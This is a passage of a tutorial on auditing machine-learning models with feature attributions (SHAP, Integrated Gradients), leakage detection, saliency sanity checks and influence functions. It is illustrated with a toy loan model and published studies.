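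The scores add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually get within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to check the total and add more points if it is off. A Shapley method would need much more computation on a 100-by-100-pixel image, since a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network.

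The engineer also has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use baselines that are meant to contain no signal. For pictures they use a black image, and for text they set the numbers that represent each word to zero. If the baseline for loan A is the average loan, Integrated Gradients gives 0.5, 0.25 and 2.0, the same as SHAP. If the baseline is a loan with average debt, average missed payments and no collections code, the code gets 3.0 out of 3.75, or 80%. Both results are correct, but they compare loan A with different baselines.

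Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method can divide credit differently, even with the same baseline, when a model does more than add its features together. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. The Shapley method gives each input half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

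### Starting with the global ranking

An engineer with thousands of explained predictions usually begins by ranking the features. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers experienced with explanation tools, and all ten used a global ranking somewhere in their work. They used it to check whether the top features were the ones they expected and to decide which to study more closely. Features are usually ranked by average absolute attribution. Over the six training loans, this average is 1.33 for the collections code, 0.42 for debt and 0.33 for missed payments.

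A feature's average attribution doesn't show how its importance varies across individual predictions. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average attribution size but second by range (the gap between its highest and lowest attributions), because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third by average size but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much smaller average but was in the top three for 34%.

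In a second study, seven of the ten developers saw several such rankings side by side. Five of them looked for features whose position changed between rankings, and used those as a starting point for finding bugs or other interesting behaviour. The extra rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. The developers' main worry was time, so a sensible compromise may be to add just one other ranking, such as the range, to the usual one.

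### Plotting attribution against value

The ranking shows how much a feature matters, but not in which direction or at which values. To see these, the engineer draws a scatter plot for each top feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. Each dot is one case. In the loan model, debt gives a straight line that rises half a point per unit of debt. The collections code gives two clusters, at −1 for loans without the code and +2 for loans with it.

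The engineer compares the shape of the plot with what a domain expert would expect. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a model of the risk of death, trained on health records of 14,407 people. In the plot for systolic blood pressure, risk started to climb at the level where doctors already knew it does. People with a reading of 180 did not all get the same attribution, because the model assigned more risk to high blood pressure in younger people. A vertical spread like this means that a feature's effect depends on other features. If a credit officer can't think of a reason for such a dependence, the engineer can colour the dots by each of the other features until she finds the one responsible.

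### Looking at individual cases

The engineer then reads some predictions one by one. She reads errors, especially confident ones, because a spurious signal that led the model to a wrong prediction will show up there. She also needs to read cases that the model got right with high confidence. A leaked feature usually makes a model's predictions correct, so it may never appear in a review of errors alone. The loan model has no errors to review, so anyone who looked only for mistakes would approve the model.

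As with the models of hospital death, testing on later data doesn't necessarily reveal leakage. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, which predicted high blood pressure partly from drugs that treat it, reported an AUROC of 0.870 on patients from a later period. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) praised that validation but argued that a major flaw undermined the result. The later records presumably contained the same kinds of prescriptions as the earlier ones.

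An engineer can't read thousands of explanations, so they have to choose which cases to look at. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. A case that relies on the same features as one already picked adds nothing to the coverage. Lundberg and colleagues instead group cases by their attributions, so two patients with the same risk for different reasons fall into different groups. An engineer could group a model's errors this way and read a few from each group.

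### When one feature dominates

A single feature that far outweighs the others is the usual sign of leakage. Outcomes such as default or death have many causes, so one field recorded in advance is rarely enough to predict most cases. The collections code is enough to predict the outcome of all six training loans.

Some features dominate for good reasons. Breiman trained a random forest to tell Republicans from Democrats in the US Congress by their votes on 16 issues. Scrambling one of the votes tripled the error, and a forest that used only this vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as one that used all 16. The members cast the vote before anyone used it to guess their party, so there is no sign of leakage, and the issue may simply have divided the parties. To tell a feature like this from a leak, the engineer needs to know when its value was recorded.

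Leakage can also occur without a dominant feature. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe a competition to predict which hospital patients would develop pneumonia. The organisers had tried to delete the diagnosis from the data, but the gaps they left still carried information about it. A feature built from these gaps scored an AUROC of about 0.84 alone, and the winning model scored 0.88. When the team left that feature out and let software build features automatically from the tables, the score was still 0.88. They concluded that the automatic features had probably captured the leak in some other form. An engineer looking for a single dominant feature in the ranking could easily have missed this leak.

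### Identifiers and proxies

An identifier, such as a customer number, shouldn't predict anything, so it is suspicious near the top of a ranking. Rosset and colleagues found that patient IDs were predictive in data from another competition, on detecting breast cancer in 1,712 patients. Of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% and 1.7% in the two higher ID ranges. The pattern held in the competition's test data too. They thought it probably arose because the organisers had combined data from several sources without fully hiding where each patient came from.

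The attributions of such a feature, plotted against its value, would jump at arbitrary numbers and stay flat in between. A medical measurement is unlikely to behave like that. A high importance score can also be a false alarm. Many tree libraries score features by how well they separate the training cases, and according to scikit-learn, this measure favours features with many distinct values. An ID number can therefore rank high without helping on new cases. Permutation importance on held-out data will show whether the model gains anything from it.

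A proxy is a feature that stands in for something else, such as the hospital, the branch or the customer's race. The typical sign is a high score for a feature that has no plausible connection to the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead.

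Since a model can switch between proxies like this, scrambling them one at a time may understate how much they matter together. Fisher and colleagues use a measure that can scramble several columns at once. They applied it to models that imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors in COMPAS scores.

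### Wrong signs and coding errors

Sometimes a feature matters about as much as expected but pushes the prediction in an unexpected direction. If the plot for missed payments sloped downwards, the model would be treating missed payments as a sign of reliability. The cause might be a reversed scale, a swapped label or a mistake in joining two tables. The unexpected direction might also be harmless, as in the parcel example, where the model was right to subtract the weight of the box. Fisher and colleagues point out that a permutation importance ratio below 1, meaning that shuffling a feature improves the model's predictions, can occur when the model has the direction of a relationship backwards. On a small dataset, the ratio can also fall below 1 by chance, which repeated shuffles will help to show.

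Coding errors tend to appear as isolated clusters of dots at impossible values. In the study by Okeson and colleagues, one developer looked into diastolic blood pressure after noticing its position in one of the rankings. The plot showed a group of patients with readings below 20, which the developer thought were unrealistic and attributed to missing or mistyped values. A loan file that records an unknown income as 0 or 999999 would produce the same kind of cluster.

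Other errors become visible only when an engineer plots the model's mistakes instead of its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues used Tree SHAP to divide a model's error, rather than its output, among the features. They trained a model on one year of data to predict how long hospital procedures would last, then ran it on the next three years of data, swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share attributed to room 6 changed clearly when the swap began. The same method also revealed a fault nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's records that affected the general anaesthesia field. The method works only once the true outcomes are known, which takes hours for an operation but can take years for a loan.

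Scores that are too similar can also point to a fault in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

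### Why pixels and words are harder to aggregate

Most of this routine depends on a feature meaning the same thing in every case. A pixel can show something different in each image, so Organization B could not usefully average its heatmaps. Super-pixels don't solve the problem, because LIME divides each picture differently and patch 12 in one photograph is unrelated to patch 12 in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as their colours, but left this to future work. An engineer with an image model therefore has to look at many heatmaps one by one. This can work well with few images, as in a test where students looked at explanations from a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

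If a model's input only records which words a document contains, each word is a column, and the engineer can rank words as she would rank the fields of a loan application. But most words appear in few documents, so a word that determines the prediction for every document containing it can still have a tiny average importance. It helps to average only over the documents that contain the word and to list how many there are.

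Networks that read words in context are harder to interpret because the same word can count for a class in one sentence and against it in another. Some also split words into pieces, so the engineer has to add up the pieces' scores before ranking whole words. Odd words can still stand out in single examples. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the word "charles" counted toward the yes-or-no class, for example in a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish. To find out whether the network relies on the name in general, an engineer would have to check the scores in other questions that contain it.

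## When does a feature ranking misstate what the model uses?

The loan model's attributions are easy to trust because the model only adds its features together, and each feature carries information the others don't. In most real data, features share information, and models combine them in more complicated ways. A feature ranking can then be wrong about what the model uses, or be accurate but measure something other than what the engineer wants to know.

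### When two features carry the same information

Suppose the loan file has a fourth column, x4, that the model ignores and that exactly copies the collections code, x3. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the code is unrelated to debt and missed payments. Loan A's Shapley values then depend on how the software fills in one copy when it is given only the other.

The earlier calculation for loan A used interventional Shapley values, which fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones. The model ignores x4, so revealing it changes nothing, and x3 gets 2.0 while x4 gets 0. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, average only over loans that match the known values. Once x4 is known to be 1, x3 must be 1 too. Whichever of x3 and x4 comes first therefore moves the expected score by 2.0, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders,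 so each gets 1.0.

Two variations on the model show what is at stake:

| Model | Interventional (x3, x4) | Conditional (x3, x4) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses x3 only, with weight 3 | 2.0, 0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Uses both columns, with weight 1.5 each | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Uses x3 only, but adds 3 points if x3 is 1 and x4 is 0 | 3.0, −1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The two columns never differ in real loans, so all three models agree on the score of every real loan, and conditional values are the same for all three. Interventional values differ between the model that uses one column and the model that uses both, and an engineer needs to know which model she has before removing a column. But interventional values are also affected by the odd rule in the last row, which applies only to loans that cannot exist.

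Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional values for almost every use, arguing that using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommended conditional values for risk management. They objected that interventional values test the model on feature combinations that never occur, and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

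Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the question. They trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index (BMI). Interventional values gave BMI no credit. Conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use, and those features got less credit as a result.

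They also trained a model on Lending Club's loans and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional order. This result was almost guaranteed, since a feature's interventional value in a linear model is exactly the amount the score changes when that feature moves to its average. Conditional values did better when the aim was to learn about the world. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional values recovered more of the 40.

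An engineer who asks what her model uses should therefore normally start with interventional values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reaches a similar view, noting that these values can show whether a model depends on BMI or on weight, which helps with debugging. Conditional values are useful when she suspects a proxy. If a lender has removed race from the data, conditional values can still give race credit when the remaining features carry the same information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where a neighbourhood stands in for race, as a case where this helps, but concludes that both kinds of value have serious problems.

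Interventional values can be misleading because they depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs. A plot in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that, with two correlated features, many of the points the method needs lie well outside the training data, where training hasn't constrained the model's output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the interventional approach to realistic combinations of features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, that an attribution is faithful only if the model has also trained on the kind of altered input the method uses. For example, if the method hides words, the model must have trained on text with hidden words. Someone designing a new model can plan for this, but an engineer with a finished one would have to retrain it.

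A simpler precaution is to add up the scores of nearly identical features. The two columns' scores total 2.0 in every cell of the table, so the engineer would investigate the collections code whichever method she used.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* similarly criticizes Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance for assigning importance to suppressors. These features, such as the weight of the empty box in the parcel example, have no statistical association with the outcome. But the model does use the box's weight, so an audit should report it.

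### When methods disagree

Two methods can rank the same features differently without either being wrong. For a loan with a debt of 5 and a collections code, the SHAP value is 2.5 for the debt and 2.0 for the code, so debt ranks first. The gradients are the model's weights, 0.5 for the debt and 3 for the code, so the code ranks first. The rankings differ because only SHAP accounts for how far this loan's debt is from the average.

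Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly ignored differences in the raw scores, which are not on the same scale, and compared the top features, their order and their signs. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

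The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in opposite directions. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and still more on news text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored whole patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. An engineer who compares methods should at least give them the same patches to score.

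Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them academics, and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0%. Their reasons were mostly the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two measured how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, is based on these 14 people.

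Even measuring how faithful a ranking is to the model may not show which features the model uses. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three gradient-based methods to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. The methods were almost equally faithful when tested by deleting the inputs each ranked highest, yet they highlighted different families of features.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make an audit easier to read, but methods that agree can all be wrong, and the training changes the model being audited. An engineer usually does better to decide what she wants to know, choose the method that measures it, and test a feature directly when methods disagree about it.

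Rankings can also change because the model has changed. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, attributions from well-performing models that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of 0.52. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in what the models use, since equally good models can rely on different features. An engineer should therefore explain the exact version she intends to deploy.

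### When a heatmap barely depends on the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways for heatmaps, also called saliency maps. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a CT scan's map looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

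Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a model. An engineer could easily mistake a sharp outline of a bird for evidence that the network had learned what birds look like.

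With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero. It therefore helps to look at the signs as well as the brightness when reading these maps.

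Later work has weakened the case against the methods that failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object in a picture that contains a single centred object. A good method should then give similar maps for the two networks. They built a task in which each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on this task, highlighting only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with the random one.

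Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, pure noise does very well on the first test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, if a network's early layers do not respond to a patch of water, randomising the later layers cannot make the water affect the prediction, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions each method rated important and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients.

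Failing the test therefore casts doubt on a method without disproving it, and even a poor method may pass. Recent papers use the test more modestly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and uses it to complement other measures. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, the test revealed that part of the ranking for one network design came from the design rather than from anything the network had learned. Deleting the top-ranked input changed the decision only about 1.7 times as often in the trained network as in a random one. The other measures missed this.

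The problem is less pressing for a loan file. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that feature-removal methods, including LIME and SHAP, reliably pass the test with random weights.

### What a score cannot show about small changes

Some failures would remain even with perfect software. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores account for the whole prediction. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

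Suppose a model predicts a borrower's risk from debt alone. Completeness then requires debt's score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If the predicted risk is the same for all debts close to this borrower's but much lower for most other borrowers, debt gets a high score even though a small change in it would have no effect. If risk instead rises steeply around the borrower's debt but happens to equal the average at that exact point, debt gets a score of zero even though a small change would alter the prediction considerably.

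The theorem generalises this. Suppose an engineer uses only a feature's score to decide whether the model responds to small changes in that feature. Her sensitivity is the probability that she flags a model that does respond, and her specificity is the probability that she clears one that doesn't, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

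which is no better than she could do by tossing a coin. The same holds for other questions about behaviour near a case, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case and that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes she is interested in. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks are normally this flexible, but linear models aren't, so the theorem does not apply to the loan model. The proof also doesn't cover a yes-or-no field such as the collections code, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

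A worst case may be rare among the models people train, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each explanation method could predict, among other things, whether changing a feature by up to 10% of its range would move the output unusually far. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

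Despite these results, SHAP can still help the engineer in an audit because it is designed to measure how much the branch moved this loan's score from the average. But a SHAP score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the branch, nor does a positive SHAP score for debt prove that more debt would raise the predicted risk.

For those questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. In their own experiments, they established the correct answers using only 20 altered copies of each case for each feature. The number of runs needed rises quickly when features have to change together. They calculate that testing whether a 5% change in a ten-pixel watermark moves the output by more than 1% would take about 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. This figure holds only if the output cannot change too abruptly.

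### When an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one

A separate line of criticism concerns Shapley values themselves. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, here called P and Q:

| P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When P is 1, the output is 1 whatever Q is, so P alone determines the prediction. Yet P's Shapley value is 0 and Q's is 0.25. Adding P first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but adding it after Q lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so P's average effect is 0. Adding Q first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and adding it after P changes nothing, so Q's average effect is 0.25.

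Critics of Shapley values call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions where Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. It does not establish how common such functions are.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame average outputs, not the Shapley formula. They propose replacing the average with a quantity based on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. If that quantity is 1 when the features guarantee it and 0 when they don't, P gets all the credit. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

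The example is less of a problem for an audit than it looks. The model uses Q whenever P is 0, so Q belongs on the list of features to investigate. P's score of zero is more dangerous, because a zero in one explanation is not enough to rule out a feature. Looking at more cases solves this problem. Over all four rows, the average size of the attributions is 0.25 for P and 0.5 for Q, so a global ranking shows that the model uses both. The example also assumes that the four combinations are equally common, and different proportions would give different scores.

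### Models built to hide a feature

Because LIME and SHAP query a model on unrealistic inputs, someone could hide a model's reliance on a forbidden feature by building the model to use that feature only on real cases. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work that demonstrated this kind of attack. It matters to a regulator or a bank that buys a model from a supplier with something to hide. An engineer auditing her own model isn't being deliberately deceived, and she can inspect the code and the training data. Unintended behaviors are a bigger concern for her, like the rule in the table that applied only to impossible loans.

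### Checking the explanation itself

In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 38.2% of respondents relied on sanity checks to evaluate their explanations and 35.3% used quantitative metrics. The easiest check is to run the method again. For methods that depend on random samples, the engineer can add samples until the scores stop changing, as Krishna and colleagues did before comparing methods. If the ranking still depends heavily on the choice of baseline or reference loans, she should report which one she used.

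She can then change the suspicious feature and see whether the prediction changes, as it did when loan A lost its collections code. If the model also used an exact copy of the code, she would have to change both columns together.

Deleting the top-ranked features is a popular version of this check, but it can mislead. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that looks for security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest cut the network's confidence by 72.33%, and Integrated Gradients did about as well, but deleting 20% of the words at random cut it by 88.13%. A program with that many words missing is so unlike the training data that almost any deletion lowers the network's confidence. This test therefore always needs random deletions for comparison.

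He and colleagues' alternative is to plant a signal whose location they know:

1. They add a small marker to some training examples and give those examples a chosen label.
2. They continue training a copy of the model on this data and save it at regular intervals.
3. For each saved version, they measure how strongly the marker pushes predictions towards the chosen label.
4. They also measure how much of the marker appears among the features that the explanation method ranks highest.

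A faithful method should highlight more of the marker as the model relies on it more. In one example with an image classifier, the correlation between highlighting and reliance was 0.979 for a gradient map and 0.607 for LIME.

An engineer could test an explanation method on the loan file by adding a meaningless column, setting it to 1 for most of the defaulted loans, and retraining a copy of the model. Before judging the ranking, she must check that changing the column changes the predictions, because a low score is correct if the model never learned to use the column. If the model does depend on it and the explanation ranks it near the bottom, she should not trust that method to find a real leak.

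The planted signal should resemble the defect the developer is worried about. A method that finds a bright tag in the corner of an X-ray may miss a difference in overall brightness between two hospitals' scanners, because that difference is spread over the whole image. The retrained copy is also a different model from the one to be deployed, so a successful test is evidence about the method and does not show that the original model is sound.

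## What do similar training samples reveal?

A feature attribution can show that loan A's score depends heavily on the collections code, but it can't show which past loans led the model to rely on that code. For that, the engineer has to look at the training data. She usually retrieves the few samples most similar to loan A and reads them next to it.

The list of similar training samples depends on what "similar" means. Two samples may be close in their raw features, such as debt and missed payments, or in the model's internal representation, which is the numbers the model computes from those features on the way to a prediction. A training sample may also be listed because it is influential, meaning the model would have made a different prediction if it had trained without it.

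### Distance in the raw features

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between two rows of data. The engineer squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Loan A and T1 differ only in missed payments, by 0.5, so their distance is 0.50. The next nearest loan is T3, at 1.12.

This search takes little compute, but its results depend on the features' units. If debt were in dollars and missed payments stayed on its present scale, debt would determine almost every comparison, so engineers normally put the features on a common scale first. The search also doesn't use the model, so Loan A would have the same neighbours under any model trained on the six loans. The list therefore describes the data and doesn't show what a particular model learned.

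### Distance in the model's representation

A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and engineers often compare samples by the numbers in the last layer before the output. Two photographs with very different pixels can have similar numbers there if the network treats them alike. The engineer runs every training sample through the network once and stores these numbers, which is practical for most classifiers.

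The loan model has no intermediate layers, but multiplying each feature by its weight before measuring distance has a similar effect, because a difference then counts only as much as it changes the score. T1 is still the nearest loan, at 0.25, but T2 is now second, at 1.03. By raw distance, T2 was fourth, behind two repaid loans. T2 and A share only the collections code. T2's borrower has below-average debt and an average number of missed payments, while A's borrower is above average on both.

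When a sample that looked distant in the raw data ranks higher by the model's measure, the engineer can ask what it has in common with her case. Here, the answer leads her to the code.

### Influence on the prediction

Closeness doesn't prove that a training sample affected the model. The direct way to measure the effect is to delete the sample, retrain, and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of 50,000 samples would take 50,000 training runs. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted the influence function, a tool from robust statistics, to estimate the effect with less computation.

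Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. In the loan model, the parameters are the three weights and the constant −1.5. Suppose one training sample z gets a little extra weight in that average. The best parameters then shift slightly, and so does the loss on the case being explained, zₜ. Deleting z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, where n is the number of training samples. A straight-line approximation to the effect gives, up to a constant factor,

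I(z, zₜ) = g(zₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, not its inputs as in Integrated Gradients. A positive score means that more weight on z would reduce the loss on zₜ, so z supports the label given to zₜ. A negative score means that z opposes it. The engineer normally uses the predicted class as the label if she wants to know what supports the prediction.

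H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. The loss curves steeply when many samples constrain a parameter, so a push from one sample barely moves it, but the same push moves it a long way when few samples do and the loss is almost flat. Multiplying the push by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the movement it would cause.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 121 trillion entries. Software approximates the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient step by step to avoid building the Hessian. According to Nematov and colleagues, the time to score a training set for one prediction still grows with the number of samples times the number of parameters. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized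 Stein Discrepancy*, judged this impractical on one A100 graphics processor for a whole ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 small pictures.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which neural networks rarely do. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the standard fixes for this problem make the formula estimate something other than the effect of deleting a sample. The loan model doesn't meet the assumption either, because its weights were specified rather than learned.

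### Gradient cosine similarity

A cheaper score leaves out the Hessian and asks whether two samples push the parameters in the same direction:

S(z, zₜ) = g(zₜ) · g(z) / (‖g(zₜ)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a gradient, and dividing by the lengths keeps S between −1 and 1. If S is close to 1, a small training step that reduces the loss on z will also reduce the loss on zₜ. If S is close to −1, the same step will increase the loss on zₜ. The engineer needs one gradient per training sample, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Storing them all for the ResNet-18 example would take 550 billion numbers, so software often recomputes the gradients or uses only those of the last layer.

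For the loan model, suppose that the score f works as in logistic regression, where the predicted probability of default is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The gradient for a loan is then

(p − y) × (x1, x2, x3, 1)

where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, and the final 1 belongs to the constant. Treating loan A as a default gives the last column of this table:

| Training loan | Recorded outcome | Raw distance from A | Distance with weighted features | Gradient cosine with A |
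|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | default | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.97 |
| T2 | default | 2.06 | 1.03 | +0.32 |
| T3 | repaid | 1.12 | 3.01 | −0.80 |
| T4 | repaid | 1.87 | 3.10 | −0.37 |
| T5 | repaid | 2.29 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| T6 | repaid | 2.35 | 3.18 | 0.00 |

T1 is the strongest supporter and T3 the strongest opponent. T3 has almost the same debt and missed payments as A, but the borrower repaid, so a training step that improves the prediction for T3 lowers A's score. When distance is measured with weighted features, T3 is about as far from A as the other repaid loans, so an engineer who wants to see which training samples oppose a prediction needs the gradient score. Finding the nearest loan of the opposite class is a separate check.

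### What to look for among the neighbours

A close neighbour with an unexpected label may be mislabelled. If the lender had mistakenly recorded T1 as repaid and the weights were unchanged, T1 would still be the nearest loan to A, but its gradient cosine would be −0.97 instead of +0.97. When such a similar loan counts this strongly against a prediction, someone should check its original record. Nematov and colleagues recommend also checking the labels of samples that support a wrong prediction, since the model may have learned the mistake from them.

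If a test case has a training neighbour at a distance of zero, the same record is probably in both sets, and the test score then partly measures memorization. Distance between raw inputs is best for finding exact copies, but a cropped or mirrored photograph can be far from the original in pixels and still close to it in the network's representation. Two different scans of the same patient can cause the same problem if one is in each set.

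A shared background or source is easier to spot in pictures than in a table of numbers. If a model calls a husky a wolf and its nearest neighbours in the training set are wolves in snow, the engineer can see the problem at once. For a loan or an X-ray, she should list where each neighbour came from, including fields the model never saw, such as the hospital, scanner or date, and compare the result with the whole training set. If 80% of the X-rays come from one hospital, about eight of every ten neighbours would be expected to come from there anyway.

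The easiest defect to miss is a neighbour whose label matches the model's prediction but which was judged similar for the wrong reason. T2 is a default and the model predicts default for A, so an engineer who looks only at the labels will see nothing odd. She has to ask why the model treats a borrower with low debt as similar to one with high debt.

### Why influence functions return outliers

Organization F, an insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study, wanted to use influence functions to find which past drivers had most affected a given driver's predicted risk. It hoped eventually to tell customers how it had priced similar drivers. Calculating the Hessian was too slow for this. More importantly, Bhatt and colleagues report that many of the influential drivers were outliers who affected the predictions for all drivers despite being unlike them.

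These results may have correctly answered a different question from the insurer's. A very unusual driver can strongly affect a model's parameters, and therefore many predictions, without resembling any of the people those predictions are about. A list of such drivers could help an engineer cleaning a dataset find data-entry errors, but it is much less helpful for understanding one prediction.

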